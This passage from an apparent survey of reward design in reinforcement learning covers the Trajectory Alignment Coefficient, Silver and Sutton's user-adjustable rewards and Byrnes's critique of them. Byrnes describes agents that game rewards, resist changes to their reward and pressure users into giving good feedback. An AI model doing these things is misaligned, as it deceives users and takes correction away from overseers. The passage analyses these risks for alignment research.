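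A tool from 2025 is meant to catch mistakes before training begins. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, ask a person to rank some possible outcomes, and then check how far a reward agrees. Their score, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, is

(P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

P is the number of pairs that the person and the reward rank in the same order, and Q is the number they rank in opposite orders. X is the number of pairs that only the reward ties, and Y is the number that only the person ties. The score runs from −1 for complete disagreement to 1 for complete agreement.

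In the earlier driving example, a person might prefer a parked car to a car that crashes on one trip in ten. Adding success and a certain crash gives four outcomes and six pairs. The reward ranks one pair in the opposite order from the person, so its score is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. Computing the score does not require writing down the true reward. Potential-based shaping leaves the score unchanged, so the tool does not flag harmless bonuses as errors.

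Muslimani and colleagues tested the score with 11 practitioners, who chose between rewards for the food-and-water world. With the score, they were 41 percent more successful at picking rewards that led to good behaviour, and 82 percent of them preferred having it. The sample was small, but the improvement was statistically significant.

The score depends on which outcomes the designer sees. In the corridor with a bonus of 0.5 for entering B, an agent in C earns 1 for going down and 0.5 for going up and out at the top. A designer who compares only these two will find perfect agreement. If someone adds the endless loop, worth 2.6, and the designer ranks it last, the score drops to −0.33. So the tool can expose a loophole someone has thought of, but a stronger agent may find one that nobody included.

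### Rewards that users can adjust

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) proposed letting rewards change while the agent is running. They expect future agents to learn mainly from their own experience, because human data and human judgement limit what a system can discover. Rewards would come from measurable things in the world, such as heart rate, exam results or carbon dioxide levels.

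A single measurement would not be enough for a general assistant, so a neural network would combine several to suit the user. For someone who wants to get fitter, the reward might be based on heart rate, sleep and steps taken. The user would also say how satisfied they were, and the network would adjust the combination to improve that satisfaction. If a system began making too many paperclips, signs of human concern would lead the network to change the reward before the system used up the Earth's resources.

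This is close to the optimal reward problem, with the user's satisfaction as the designer's objective. Silver and Sutton note the connection in a footnote, where they describe the adjustable reward as an intrinsic reward and cite the 2004 playroom paper. Because a person supplies the feedback, nobody has to write down the right objective in advance.

They wrote that the plan offers "no guarantee of perfect alignment" and that people have fewer chances to step in when agents act alone for long periods.

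Steven Byrnes, who works on aligning agents of this kind, replied within weeks in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*. He agreed that such agents may be how powerful AI arrives, but argued that the plan would fail. If the reward is based on steps recorded by a fitness tracker, the agent can strap the tracker to a paint shaker. If it is based on the user's health, a powerful enough agent can force the user to exercise. Byrnes argued that adjusting the mixture of rewards does not help if every available mixture rewards something terrible.

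The user's feedback is supposed to catch such problems, but Byrnes gave two reasons why it might not. An agent that pursues its present reward has a reason to stop the user from changing that reward. If the agent's goal is instead to get good feedback, it has a reason to pressure or manipulate the user into giving it. Byrnes cited Dewey's 2011 paper to support his claim that all this was known long ago.

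Byrnes accepts that correcting an agent after it misbehaves works well today and will keep working for a while. He expected companies to fix the dishonesty of models like o3 this way, without new ideas. His objection concerns agents that plan well enough to anticipate the correction. The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether people will notice a bad reward while they can still change it.

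Some of the evidence above supports each side. If the drop from 73 to 11 percent between two Anthropic models came from better training, it is the kind of repair that Silver and Sutton have in mind. The sudden shifts that Pan and colleagues found suggest that signs of trouble may come late. Neither result involved an agent that tried to prevent its own correction, which is what Byrnes worries about, so the argument for that concern still rests on reasoning much like Omohundro's.

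Byrnes's strongest claim is that such agents would by default be indifferent to whether people live or die. He acknowledges that this depends on their having little of the human-like behaviour that language models learn from text, and he exempts today's language models. An agent built by adding more reinforcement learning to a language model falls somewhere between these two cases, so it is hard to say whether his claim would apply to it.

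### A field of reward design

In December 2025, Byrnes published a more general appeal, *We need a field of Reward Function Design*. He complained that a 300-page textbook on reinforcement learning typically spends a few paragraphs on what the reward should be and the rest on how to maximise it. To show that the question is difficult, he compared a penalty for lying with a penalty for getting caught lying. Only the first sounds sensible, but the two are the same in practice because the program can only penalise the lies it detects.

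Byrnes suggested studying the human brain, whose built-in rewards lead at least some people to be kind when nobody is watching. Singh, Lewis and Barto had also looked to biology to ask where rewards come from, but they wanted to explain curiosity and play, while Byrnes wants to explain compassion. His essay does not mention their work.

One reader asked Byrnes how his proposed field related to existing work on inverse reinforcement learning and the theory of reward learning. He answered that both belong in the field, as do curiosity and reward shaping, and that it needs more ideas. He also doubted that inferring people's preferences would solve the problems that worry him most, partly because the agent would first have to work out which part of its world model represents a human.

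The objection has some merit. In *The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda*, Joar Skalse describes most of his doctoral research as an attempt to give "the field of reward learning" a theoretical foundation, and his theorem on hackable rewards addresses exactly what Byrnes says people neglect. The second edition of Sutton and Barto's textbook also has a section on designing rewards. But Byrnes asked for a "far more robust" field, not a new one, and he is right that little of the existing work identifies which reward would make a very capable agent care about people.

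Researchers have meanwhile continued to design rewards for ordinary tasks. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) extends the 2025 score from choosing rewards to learning them. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) cites programs in which language models write reward functions and improve them over many rounds. One of these, REvolve, evolves rewards much as Niekum did in 2010, but uses human feedback instead of a known score. Both papers also cite one of the alignment warnings, "Concrete Problems in AI Safety".

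Research on the larger danger also continues. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) notes that known examples of reward hacking have typically been benign. It discusses them alongside research on limiting how hard an agent optimises and on the economics of employers and employees. In an experiment the same year, Metoyer combined Singh's kind of reward with a test for wireheading.
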